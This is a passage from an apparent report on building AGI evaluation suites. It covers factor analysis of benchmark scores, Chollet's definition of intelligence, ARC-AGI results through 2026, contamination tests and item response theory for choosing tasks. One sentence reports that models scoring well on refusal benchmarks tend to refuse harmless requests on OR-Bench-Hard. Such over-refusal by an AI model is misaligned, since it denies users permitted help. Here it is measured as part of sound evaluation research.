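| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise to developers all training larger versions of much the same kind of model at the time. The later fall coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and he sees it as a sign of specialisation. This is plausible, but the last group has only four models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) notes that *n* models cannot reveal more than *n* − 1 dimensions, so with four models the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot test the result for this group.

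Saturation could also have caused part of the fall. When nearly every model scores above 90% on a test, the few points between them may come mostly from chance and faulty items, and such differences do not correlate with scores on other tests. The best models had reached that stage on school arithmetic by late 2024. A fair comparison would need harder tests and many more models from the same period.

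### Shared training data and a narrow choice of tests

Nearly all large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. If that text includes a lot of biology and a lot of programming, models that learn more from it will improve at both, and the scores will correlate even if the two skills have nothing else in common. Developers also prepare their models for several popular benchmarks at once. Psychologists have less of this problem because the people they test were not designed to do well on a particular set of tests.

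A narrow choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem for an AGI suite. The ADeLe Team, who favour a different method, point out that factor analysis misses abilities that the models all have or all lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on a test of long-term memory storage, so the test would have added nothing to a factor analysis of those two models, yet that gap is one of the most important things to know about them.

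*The Evaluation Blind Spot* states more formally that the number of dimensions that stand out from chance is only a minimum for the number of abilities, because there may be others that no benchmark tests or that hardly vary between models. The studies above used mostly written and programming tasks, with little or no physical movement, social interaction or learning over weeks. Their results justify using a short list of tasks to rank models on familiar kinds of test, but not leaving those other abilities out of a suite.

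### A summary of scores or a cause of them

A general factor, or *g*, summarises correlations, and the same correlations can have different causes. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical factor from general intelligence in the sense of a real capacity that makes people or machines good at many things. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson argued that tests correlate because each draws on a sample from a large set of small abilities, and the samples overlap. Both explanations predict positive correlations.

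Epoch AI makes a similar distinction between two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Overall benchmark scores would still rise together, because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to train for all of them.

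The difference matters when a suite is used to support claims about tasks it does not include. In the deep world, a system with a high general score would probably do well on a new kind of task, whereas in the contingent world it might fail unless its developer had prepared it for something similar. Epoch AI considers its second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

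An unusual test that no model has seen would provide better evidence. If its scores closely followed the general factor, the deep explanation would be more likely. Epoch AI admits that such a test is hard to find, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known tests may mislead.

### Models with several dimensions

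If one factor is not enough, several should predict scores better. Zhu tested this on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, predicting each from the other eleven in his set. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81%. The gain was too consistent to be chance under linear prediction methods, but the average predicted better under methods that use decision trees. The four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, and the extra factors also helped predict most of the academic tests. Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of the differences between models but misses some that are worth reporting.

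Kearns combined factor analysis with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size. He suspected that the general factor largely reflected size, because larger models do better on most tests. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis gave a general factor with 72% of the common variance. When he let ability depend on size and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, the general factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%.

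That result supports his suspicion less than it seems to, because most of it comes from the change of curve. When he tried the S-shaped curve without size, he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). In Zhu's data, a similar change had the opposite effect and made the general factor larger. Kearns's full model predicted hidden tasks with a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64).

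A four-axis version of Epoch's index, from the summer of 2026, extends the item response model instead. Each system or group of people has four abilities, *θ*₁ to *θ*₄, and the expected score on a benchmark is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*),

where *c* is the chance score, *d* is the difficulty, σ is the logistic function, and each *a* sets how much the benchmark depends on one ability. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Separate axes allow for the difference between what people and machines find hard, which a single scale has to ignore. The best models come out above every human group on scientific knowledge. On puzzles they are probably above average people but below experts.

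These axes depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated fits produced different axes until the builders required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and assumed that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten fits placed the human groups differently. The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, and a version that required every ability at once did not settle on a solution.

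The ADeLe Team define the abilities before they look at any scores. Their method uses 18 scales, including attention, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of different sciences. Annotators rate how much of each ability a question demands, using a written guide that describes each level of each scale. A model's results then show how far up each scale it can go before it starts to fail. Adding a new model therefore does not change what the scales mean, whereas it can change what the factors mean in a factor analysis.

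Researchers can also use the ratings to check what a benchmark measures. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were said to test with those needed to answer their questions. For nine of them, including sets of questions from the LSAT and SAT entrance exams, the two lists had nothing in common. The best match was SciBench, a set of science problems, for which 40% of the abilities appeared on both lists.

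For 15 language models, the profiles also predicted which questions from unfamiliar tasks a model would answer correctly. When comparing a question the model got right with one it got wrong, the method gave the question it got right a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the first version of the scales was designed for language models, so it does not yet cover images or robots. The team say that the initial list of abilities matters less than whether it predicts results on new tasks. A builder could therefore start with an existing taxonomy and revise it when the predictions fail.

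## Unseen tasks, leaked tasks and saturated tasks

The best evidence of general ability would come from tasks that are new to a system, but it is hard to be sure a task is new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that AI tests mostly ignored this problem. He proposed a definition of intelligence that takes a system's preparation into account, and introduced a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1.

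### Chollet's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the process of acquiring skills, and skill is the product of that process.
2. People have limited time to practise, so great skill in a person is usually a sign of an ability to learn.
3. Developers can raise a machine's skill at almost any fixed task by supplying more training data or building in more knowledge.
4. A machine's high score on a fixed task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless the tester knows how much data and knowledge went into it.
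5. A test of generality must control for both, and must measure how well a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for.

The first step is a definition, which a critic can reject. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The second step explains why people overrate machines such as Watson. *Paper Summary*, a blog post on Chollet's work, points out that in humans, but not in machines, great skill implies an ability to learn.

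ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, illustrates the third step. Unizen AI, a Swedish company, built an engine that solves each task with mathematical models made for that task, without a language model or any training. At the guidance level that supplies only the objective and the data, the engine scored 79.92 out of 100, compared with 51.60 for the best system in the benchmark's paper. The engine's score is the company's own unofficial measurement. Even if it is accurate, it gives no reason to expect the engine to solve a new task in another field.

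Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation from a stronger kind, developer-aware generalisation. System-centric generalisation is success in situations that are new to the system, although its developers may have planned for them. For example, a program that has learned addition might be given a sum it has not seen. Developer-aware generalisation is success in situations that are new to the developers too, and Metaculus hoped to test it with tasks kept secret from them. A developer-aware test of the addition program might use a number notation invented on the day of the test.

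His definition of intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gets from what it already knows and what it experiences. In simplified notation,

*I* = average over tasks *T* of *w*(*T*) × Σ *p*(*C*) × *G* / (*B* + *E*),

where the sum runs over the possible courses of training *C* that bring the system to a chosen level of skill. The other terms mean the following:

- *w*(*T*) is the value that the tester gives to reaching that level on task *T*.
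- *p*(*C*) is the probability of the course of training.
- *G* is the generalisation difficulty, the share of a solution that the training situations did not already supply.
- *B* is the built-in knowledge, the share of a solution that the system had before training began.
- *E* is the experience, the amount of relevant information that the system received in training.

Suppose two systems each solve 80% of a set of puzzles, so they tie on a leaderboard. With one task, one course of training and a weight of 1, the first system has a *G* of 0.5, a *B* of 0.2 and an *E* of 0.3, so its value is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0. The second system has the same *B* but has practised on thousands of puzzles, so its *E* is 4.8. Its *G* is only 0.1 because the practice puzzles resembled the test. Its value is 0.1 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.02, a fiftieth of the first system's.

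Nobody can calculate these values for a real system. Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so they share the problems of Legg and Hutter's measure. Most developers also do not disclose the training data that the calculation would need.

### Systems that have practised

The ARC-AGI puzzles indirectly limit how much preparation can help. They require only core knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are hidden.

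By late 2025 these controls were weakening. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation's review of that year's results, reports evidence from tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The harness gave the model grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers have in the public puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that its data was well represented in the model. Training on the public puzzles can help a model do well on private ones it has never seen, because the two sets are so similar. The foundation could not tell whether this training was deliberate or how much it had helped.

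Competitors openly practise for the contest. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winning team relied heavily on synthetic data, or artificial puzzles for training. By Chollet's definition, such a system deserves less credit than its score suggests, though it still has to work out a new rule for each test puzzle. ARC Prize accepts that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt.

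The same puzzles are more informative when the preparation is limited and public. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random values, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from scratch in an hour and a half, using about a thousand puzzles. He argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, relied on built-in knowledge instead. Their program uses hand-written pattern-matchers and no neural network, and it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would hide these differences. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026),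 a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

### Whether the origin of a skill matters

A good reply to Chollet is that users need the skill and have little reason to care how the system got it. Someone who wants a correct tax return gains nothing from knowing that the software learned tax law from ten examples rather than ten million. Inefficient learning also matters less for machines than for people, because a developer can train a system once and then copy it, whereas every new accountant has to study.

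ARC Prize's own analysis partly supports this reply. According to ARC Prize, AI can already reliably automate a field if the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and the answers can be checked. Developers could in principle automate fields one at a time until they had covered most paid work. But gathering the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, and ARC Prize thinks many fields are not yet worth the cost.

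The reply works for the kinds of task a suite has sampled, as long as the items have not leaked. It works less well for predictions about other tasks, because testers then need to know whether the system learned something general or only what its developers prepared it for. An AGI suite is used to support claims about both sampled and unsampled tasks, so it needs tests of learning as well as tests of skill.

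A test of learning can be narrow too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC-AGI may define AGI so narrowly that it measures only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The evidence from ARC-AGI comes mostly from coloured-grid puzzles, although the general argument for testing new skills does not depend on them.

### The ARC-AGI series

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2024, LeGris and colleagues at New York University tested more than 1,700 people and found an average score of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. OpenAI's o3 reached 53% at medium effort in April 2025.

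ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the format, but its designers chose puzzles that resist brute-force search through huge numbers of possible rules. People averaged 60%, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. The same version of o3 scored 3.0%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and must explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and they could solve every game. The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is probably better than a typical player's performance.

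| Date | Test | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | o3 at medium effort |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | Gemini 3 Pro with extra software from the company Poetiq |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | Score in OpenAI's own table |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | Best model at launch |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
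| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the Standard harness, but Astra had already reached 99.9% in September with its provider's memory features. The newest figure is from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. Small open systems also improved quickly. The winner of the 2025 contest on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 24.03%. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

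### What to make of the fast rise

In the harness with memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines. It describes an almost binary pattern in which a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once it works out how a game functions.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn an unfamiliar task from little experience of it. But the count of actions covers only experience inside the game. Chollet's definition also includes what a player knew beforehand, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People start with knowledge from evolution and from years of handling objects, and there is no agreed way to compare that with a model's training.

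Practice on similar games is a more plausible explanation for Astra's 62.7% than heavy prompt optimisation, since developers had the public games from March onwards. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's records rely on such optimisation, but it is unlikely to explain this score because ARC Prize controls the Standard harness and the games in the official test are hidden.

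Fast saturation is consistent with Chollet's premises. If developers can raise a system's skill by preparing it for a test, scores on any famous test should rise quickly once developers start to care about it. However, this also makes the theory hard to test, because its supporters can attribute a low score to a lack of intelligence and a high one to preparation. A fairer test is whether a system that has mastered one version does well on the next before its developers can prepare it. o3 failed this test in moving from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* likewise found that the methods of the time did not generalise robustly across versions.

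Even those failures are weak evidence, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score at launch is partly a result of that selection. It proves that a gap exists but is little help in estimating how large the gap is across ordinary tasks. Better evidence would come from new tasks that designers wrote for people without first checking which ones defeat current models.

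Scores have also recovered faster. ARC-AGI-1 lasted more than five years, whereas the best scores on both later versions passed 50% within about seven months of the first figures in the table. This could mean newer models learn more generally, or that developers now spend much more on each new test.

Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By that standard, saturating ARC-AGI-3, or any other single version, is only one step. When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It notes that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules, unlike most of the real world. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

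### Telling leaks, test preparation and progress apart

A score can rise because test items leaked into the training data, because developers prepared for that kind of test, or because the system became more capable. A tester can separate these by comparing gains on three sets of tasks:

| Explanation | Old items | New items of the same kind | A different kind of task that needs the same ability |
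|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Score rises | Little change | Little change |
| Optimisation towards the test | Score rises | Score rises | Little change |
| Real progress | Score rises | Score rises | Score rises |

Contamination, optimisation and real progress usually all contribute to a gain. Suppose a new model gains 30 points over its predecessor on the old items, 22 on new items of the same kind and 12 on a different kind of task. If the three sets are equally hard, about eight points of the 30-point gain come from contamination, ten from optimisation and 12 from real progress. This estimate is rough because, with 100 items in each set and scores near 50%, the difference between scores on two sets has a standard error of about seven points. The tester would need several hundred items to be confident about a gap of eight.

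Contamination sometimes leaves traces. Developers can search their training data for long passages from the test. Outsiders can give a model the first half of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or check its output for details that the item never mentioned, such as the edit_only parameter that GPT-5.2 predicted on SWE-bench Verified. They can also write a new version of a test. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI did this for the school mathematics set GSM8K and found that some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well as on the originals.

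Optimisation is harder to catch because the system has not seen the test items. One method is to change how a task looks without changing what it requires, for example by replacing the numbers in an ARC puzzle with letters. A large drop in score suggests the system had learned the format. Another method is to predict a model's score on a benchmark from its results on other tests and check whether it does much better than predicted. Neither method proves intent, and a real strength can produce the same results, so the case for optimisation is strongest when several kinds of evidence support it.

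For real progress, the tester needs a gain that also appears on unfamiliar tasks in the same harness and with the same budget.

### Remedies and their costs

Private test sets are the usual protection against leaks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* considers existing benchmarks insufficient partly because many of the good ones are fully public. But testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the developer's servers. ARC Prize therefore scores commercial models on a "semi-private" set and keeps another set for contest entries that run offline. This protects the second set, but the best commercial models cannot be tested on it unless their owners hand them over. Hidden questions are also hard for outsiders to audit, and they do not stop developers from practising on similar public ones.

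Introducing new tasks every year makes it harder for developers to prepare, especially if the format changes too, but it takes considerable work. By December 2025, ARC Prize had spent six months focused on ARC-AGI-3, with launch still months away, and it planned hundreds of games. It paid its human testers $115 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed. With about 500 testers, the session fees alone came to at least $57,500. New tasks in the old format would cost less, but developers could train for them in advance.

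A program that generates tasks can supply as many as the tester wants at almost no cost per item, so no item has to appear twice. But all the tasks come from one family, and a developer who obtains the generator, or writes a similar one, can train a system on millions of examples. Generated tasks therefore do much more to stop systems from memorising particular items than to stop developers from optimising for that family of tasks. People also have to check that the tasks are solvable and differ in more than their numbers and names.

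Nobody yet knows the answers to questions about future events, so the answers cannot leak. The tester only has to ensure that the system finishes before the event. However, results take weeks or months to arrive. They also depend partly on luck, because events that a good forecaster gives a 90% chance still fail to happen one time in ten, so comparing two similar systems takes hundreds of questions. The method also tests only forecasting, whereas the other three methods can cover almost any ability.

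Of these remedies, only changing the kind of task directly addresses Chollet's concern, but it is also the most expensive. A suite could use it for a few parts that test learning and use private items for parts that test established skills.

### How often to replace parts, and how to link them

Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated in little more than a year. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, a figure also reported in Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50. Removing the seven problems would have raised the earlier score to at most about 6%. Corrected answers may have raised it further, but could hardly account for a rise of over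 90 points.

The best score rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, which is about 6.6 units on the logistic curve of an item response model. At a steady rate in those units, it would have taken only about nine months to go from 10% to 90%, the range in which a test separates the leading systems well. If a replacement takes a year to write and check, its builder has to start before the current part is in use.

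A renewed suite stays comparable only if the old and new editions overlap. Suppose an older model scores 60% on this year's edition and 45% on next year's. With a slope of 1 for both, the new edition is harder by

ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.45 / 0.55) = 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61 units.

If a new model then scores 55% on the new edition, its expected score on the old one is about 69%, which is higher than the older model's 60%. Comparing the raw scores of 55% and 60% would make the new model look worse.

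Testing old models on new tasks is safer than testing new models on old tasks, which may have leaked and so look easier than they are. An old model that nobody has retrained cannot have seen tasks written after its release. Companies eventually withdraw their older commercial models, so the builder should keep copies of several open models of different strengths.

The models that link two tests should also score near the middle on both. In one edition of Epoch's data, five models took both GSM8K and a practice version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. All five scored above 80% on GSM8K and below 8% on the practice AIME, so small errors near the ends of the two scales could noticeably change the estimated distance between the tests. A third test of intermediate difficulty would give a firmer link, and a builder can add it before the easier test saturates.

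## How to value a candidate task

A builder who renews part of a suite every year will have more candidate tasks than the budget allows. The builder can rank them by priority, which here means the information expected from a task about a stated question, divided by the task's cost. The builder has to state the question first, because a task's value depends on it. Someone listing the human abilities that a system lacks might learn a lot from a test of musical rhythm, but a company choosing a model for programming work would learn nothing useful from it, even if the test separated the models perfectly.

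*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking, before adding a benchmark, whether the suite already captures the ability it tests, whether it distinguishes models in a new way, whether it is aligned with the other scores, and how much information it adds. An AGI suite needs further checks because a task can be informative about the wrong ability, a system can pass it using a shortcut, and comparisons with people are expensive.

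### Power to separate current systems

A task that every system passes cannot separate them, and neither can one that every system fails. Item response theory turns this into a formula. If a system passes an item with probability *p*, the item's information about that system's ability is

*I* = *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *a* is the item's slope. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table assumes a slope of 1.

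| Chance of passing | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 526 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 859 |

Doubling an item's slope quadruples the information it gives at a given pass rate, but a steep item is useful over a narrower range of ability. For a system two units above an item's difficulty, a slope of 2 gives less information (0.07) than a slope of 1 (0.10). A suite for proto-AGIs of very different strengths therefore needs items at many levels of difficulty.

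The formula applies to single items, so a benchmark's average score can mislead. If a system scores 50% because it always passes half the items and always fails the other half, the benchmark provides very little information about the system's exact ability.

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated the properties of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The difficulty of the hardest items rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0 on the same scale, so most of the items gave little information about those models. The estimates for individual items are probably rough, because the study estimated four properties per item from the results of only 12 models.

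### Overlap with what the suite already measures

An invented example shows why the most informative task can be a poor addition. Suppose a builder wants a profile of four abilities and measures uncertainty about each by its variance (the squared standard error), which starts at 1. Tests with total information *J* reduce the variance to about 1 / (1 + *J*). The existing suite has a *J* of 19 for programming, 9 for mathematics, 1 for social understanding and 0 for long-term memory. The builder can add only one new set of 20 items.

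| Candidate set | Slope | Pass rate | Information | Variance before and after | Reduction | Cost | Reduction per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 2 | 50% | 20.0 | 0.050, 0.025 | 0.025 | $5,000 | 0.005 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 97% | 1.3 | 0.100, 0.088 | 0.012 | $1,000 | 0.012 |
| Social understanding | 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.500, 0.143 | 0.357 | $10,000 | 0.036 |
| Memory over several days | 1 | 20% | 3.2 | 1.000, 0.238 | 0.762 | $40,000 | 0.019 |

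Software repair is by far the most informative set on its own, but it adds the least information per dollar because the suite already measures programming well. Social understanding is the best purchase, although the memory tasks would remove more uncertainty at four times the price. If the builder only wanted to choose a programming model, software repair would be the only set worth buying.

The example treats the four abilities as unrelated, but scores on familiar tests correlate strongly. If the existing suite already predicted 64% of the variation in memory, the starting variance would be 0.36. The memory tasks would then reduce it by only 0.19, which would make them no better value than software repair. But nobody can estimate this correlation for an untested ability.

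Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, studies the related problem of choosing which existing benchmarks to run on a new model to predict its scores on the rest. He describes a small suite with three nearly identical chemistry tests, two other tests, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. After one chemistry test is selected, choosing the test with the least predictable result means adding the outlier, which doesn't help predict any other score. Smola prefers a coverage rule, which scores a selection by how well each benchmark in the suite is represented by its closest substitute in the selection. Under this rule, the average is chosen second because it can stand in for two other tests.

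On 11 tables of public scores, this rule was never significantly worse than the information-based rules and was significantly better in about half the comparisons. But the gain over random selection can be small. Five well-chosen MMLU subjects accounted for 92% of the variation in the others, while five random ones accounted for 89%.

Coverage is useful to a developer who wants to forecast a known set of scores with little testing. It is less useful for deciding what an AGI suite should contain, because an outlier may be the only test of a neglected ability. Smola found that benchmarks selected without considering a particular group predicted that group's scores no better than randomly selected benchmarks did.

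Two tests can also overlap when the same trait raises a model's score on one and lowers it on the other. Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. Averaging the three scores therefore partly hides the difference between cautious and permissive models.

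### The ability claimed, and ways around it

The information formula does not identify which ability an item measures. A set of questions may separate systems sharply because some systems follow the answer format better. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmark scores often overstate capability because they hide the mix of skills a task demands. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but as Ben Goertzel pointed out in a 2011 discussion, the narrow programs that solved analogy problems fairly well had none of them.

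A builder can check the link by asking what else should change if the claim is true. For example, a system that gains a better memory should get better at remembering conversations and routes as well as lists of words. If it improves only on the lists, the word-list task deserves a lower priority, even if its slope is steep.

Shortcuts reduce a task's value, and the builder can partly calculate by how much. Zhou and colleagues give each item a guessing rate, the chance of success without the ability being tested. With a slope of 1 and no guessing, an item gives 0.25 units of information about a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty. If the guessing rate is 25%, as on a four-option question, their formula gives 0.15, so the builder would need two thirds more items for the same precision.

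Memorised answers are a harder case, but experiments can estimate how much they inflate scores. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) trained three small Llama models on one version of a test and compared their gains on that version with their gains on others. The smallest model gained 7.6 points on the version it had trained on, but only 1.3 when the answer options were in a different order. On a separate set of questions it gained 2.0 points or less. A builder can run the same experiment on candidate tasks and prefer those where training raises scores only a little, or also raises them on different questions.

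### Cost, including human baselines

Tasks differ so much in size that counting them is a poor way to budget a suite. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. With a budget of 1% of all the questions, Smola's coverage rule explained 84% of the variation in scores when it factored in subject size and 37% when it did not. Random choice explained 71%, more than the rule that ignored size.

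Choosing items carefully has a cost of its own. *Scales++* (2025) gives the total number of model calls as

*k* × *m* + *ℓ* × *N*,

where *m* is the number of models to test, *k* is the number of items each one takes, *N* is the size of the full benchmark, and *ℓ* is the number of calls needed beforehand to learn about each item. Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 items and the builder will test 50 models on 100 of them. If the builder first has to run 30 older models on everything, the total is 155,000 calls, compared with 250,000 for giving all 50 models the full benchmark. A method that needs only one call per item to describe what it demands reduces the total to 10,000.

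*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance, so a builder who needs a human baseline will often have to pay for one. This is mostly a one-off cost. A $30,000 baseline adds $600 per system if 50 systems are tested, but $6,000 if the test saturates after five. Baselines cost the most for long tasks, because people have to be paid for every hour. In the invented example, most of the $40,000 for the memory tasks could be spent bringing the same people back several days later.

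### Shortening the tests

Builders can lower the cost of a task by using fewer of its items. Kipnis and colleagues shortened six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, from 28,632 items to 858, just under 3%. Using results from more than 5,000 language models, they removed items that were too easy or on which the models hardly differed, then used random trials to choose 350 items per benchmark. Finally, they estimated each item's difficulty and slope, divided the range of ability into bands, and kept the most informative item in each band.

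Scores on the short version predicted a model's average over the six full benchmarks with a typical error of 0.58 percentage points. The best of 10,000 random selections of the same size had an error of 0.80 points. Careful selection helped, but most of the reduction in length was possible because the benchmarks had far more items than they needed.

A fixed short test has to include easy items for weak systems and hard ones for strong systems, while an adaptive test chooses items for each system as it runs. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a loop that estimates the system's ability, gives it the unused item with the most information at that level, and updates the estimate. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

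Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this adaptive method on six language models at many stages of their training. They used results on one benchmark to predict how the models would rank on another meant to test the same ability. With ten items per benchmark, the average error in rank was 20.0 places using the percentage correct on random items, 14.1 using an item response model on random items, and 10.1 using the adaptive test. More than half of the improvement therefore came from better scoring, and the rest from better choice of items. With 500 items, the adaptive test's average error was only 0.8 places lower than that of the percentage correct on random items.

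The adaptive test also chose fewer faulty questions. Random samples of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.75 items with known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive test's 100 items. When an item has a wrong answer key, strong models usually pass it no more often than weak ones, so it has a shallow slope and the method rarely chooses it.

Selecting tasks carefully does not always work better than choosing them at random. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), careful selection preserved model rankings better than random choice for time-series classification, where systems assign sequences of measurements to categories, but had little advantage for recommender systems. Smola found no method significantly better than random on a table in which too few models had been tested on the same benchmarks. A new suite is likely to have the same shortage of shared results,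 so its builder should probably start with random samples from each kind of task.

### Why old models are a poor guide to new kinds of system

Methods that choose informative items rely on the answers of past models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) tested how well such methods work when new models are much better than past ones. They used the results of 30 models to choose 10% of the items from seven datasets. When the new models were similar to the old ones, predictions from the chosen items had a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the average on random items. When they chose items using only the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, the error rose to 11.4 points, while the error for random items rose only to 3.8.

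That failure may be partly due to the prediction formula, which was fitted to the relationship between items and totals among weak models. A method based on item response theory did much better under the same conditions, with an error of 4.3. Leaving out a whole developer's family of models barely changed the error, so the type of model mattered less than its strength. But those families were all language models, so the result gives little assurance about a system with, say, a lasting memory, which might pass a different set of items.

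Smola's results are more encouraging. His coverage rule still ranked at or near the top when tested on models released after the selection, although he split each dataset by date only once. The two findings are compatible, because choosing whole benchmarks is a different task and his newer models were not always so far ahead of the older ones.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that their method gives all items that no past model has solved the same maximum difficulty, so it cannot tell which of them are harder when a stronger model arrives. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns more generally that subsets chosen using existing models may lose coverage and distinguish newer models less well.

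If the suite is meant to last, the builder should therefore include systems that do not exist yet when calculating expected information. Suppose every current system fails a set of memory items, and the builder thinks there is a 30% chance that next year's best system will pass half of them. The 30% is a guess, but leaving the items out would treat the chance as zero. With a slope of 1, each item has an expected information of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. That is more than twice the value of an item that current systems pass 97% of the time, and next year's system will probably pass that item even more often.

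### Splitting a task into steps

The whole task may be so hard for a proto-AGI that the result gives no information. For this reason, the commenter who proposed the road-sign task wanted to divide it into steps. The builder could test separately whether a system notices the sign, reads it, works out what it requires, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. Each test after the first would supply the correct result of the previous step, so that an early mistake would not affect the later tests.

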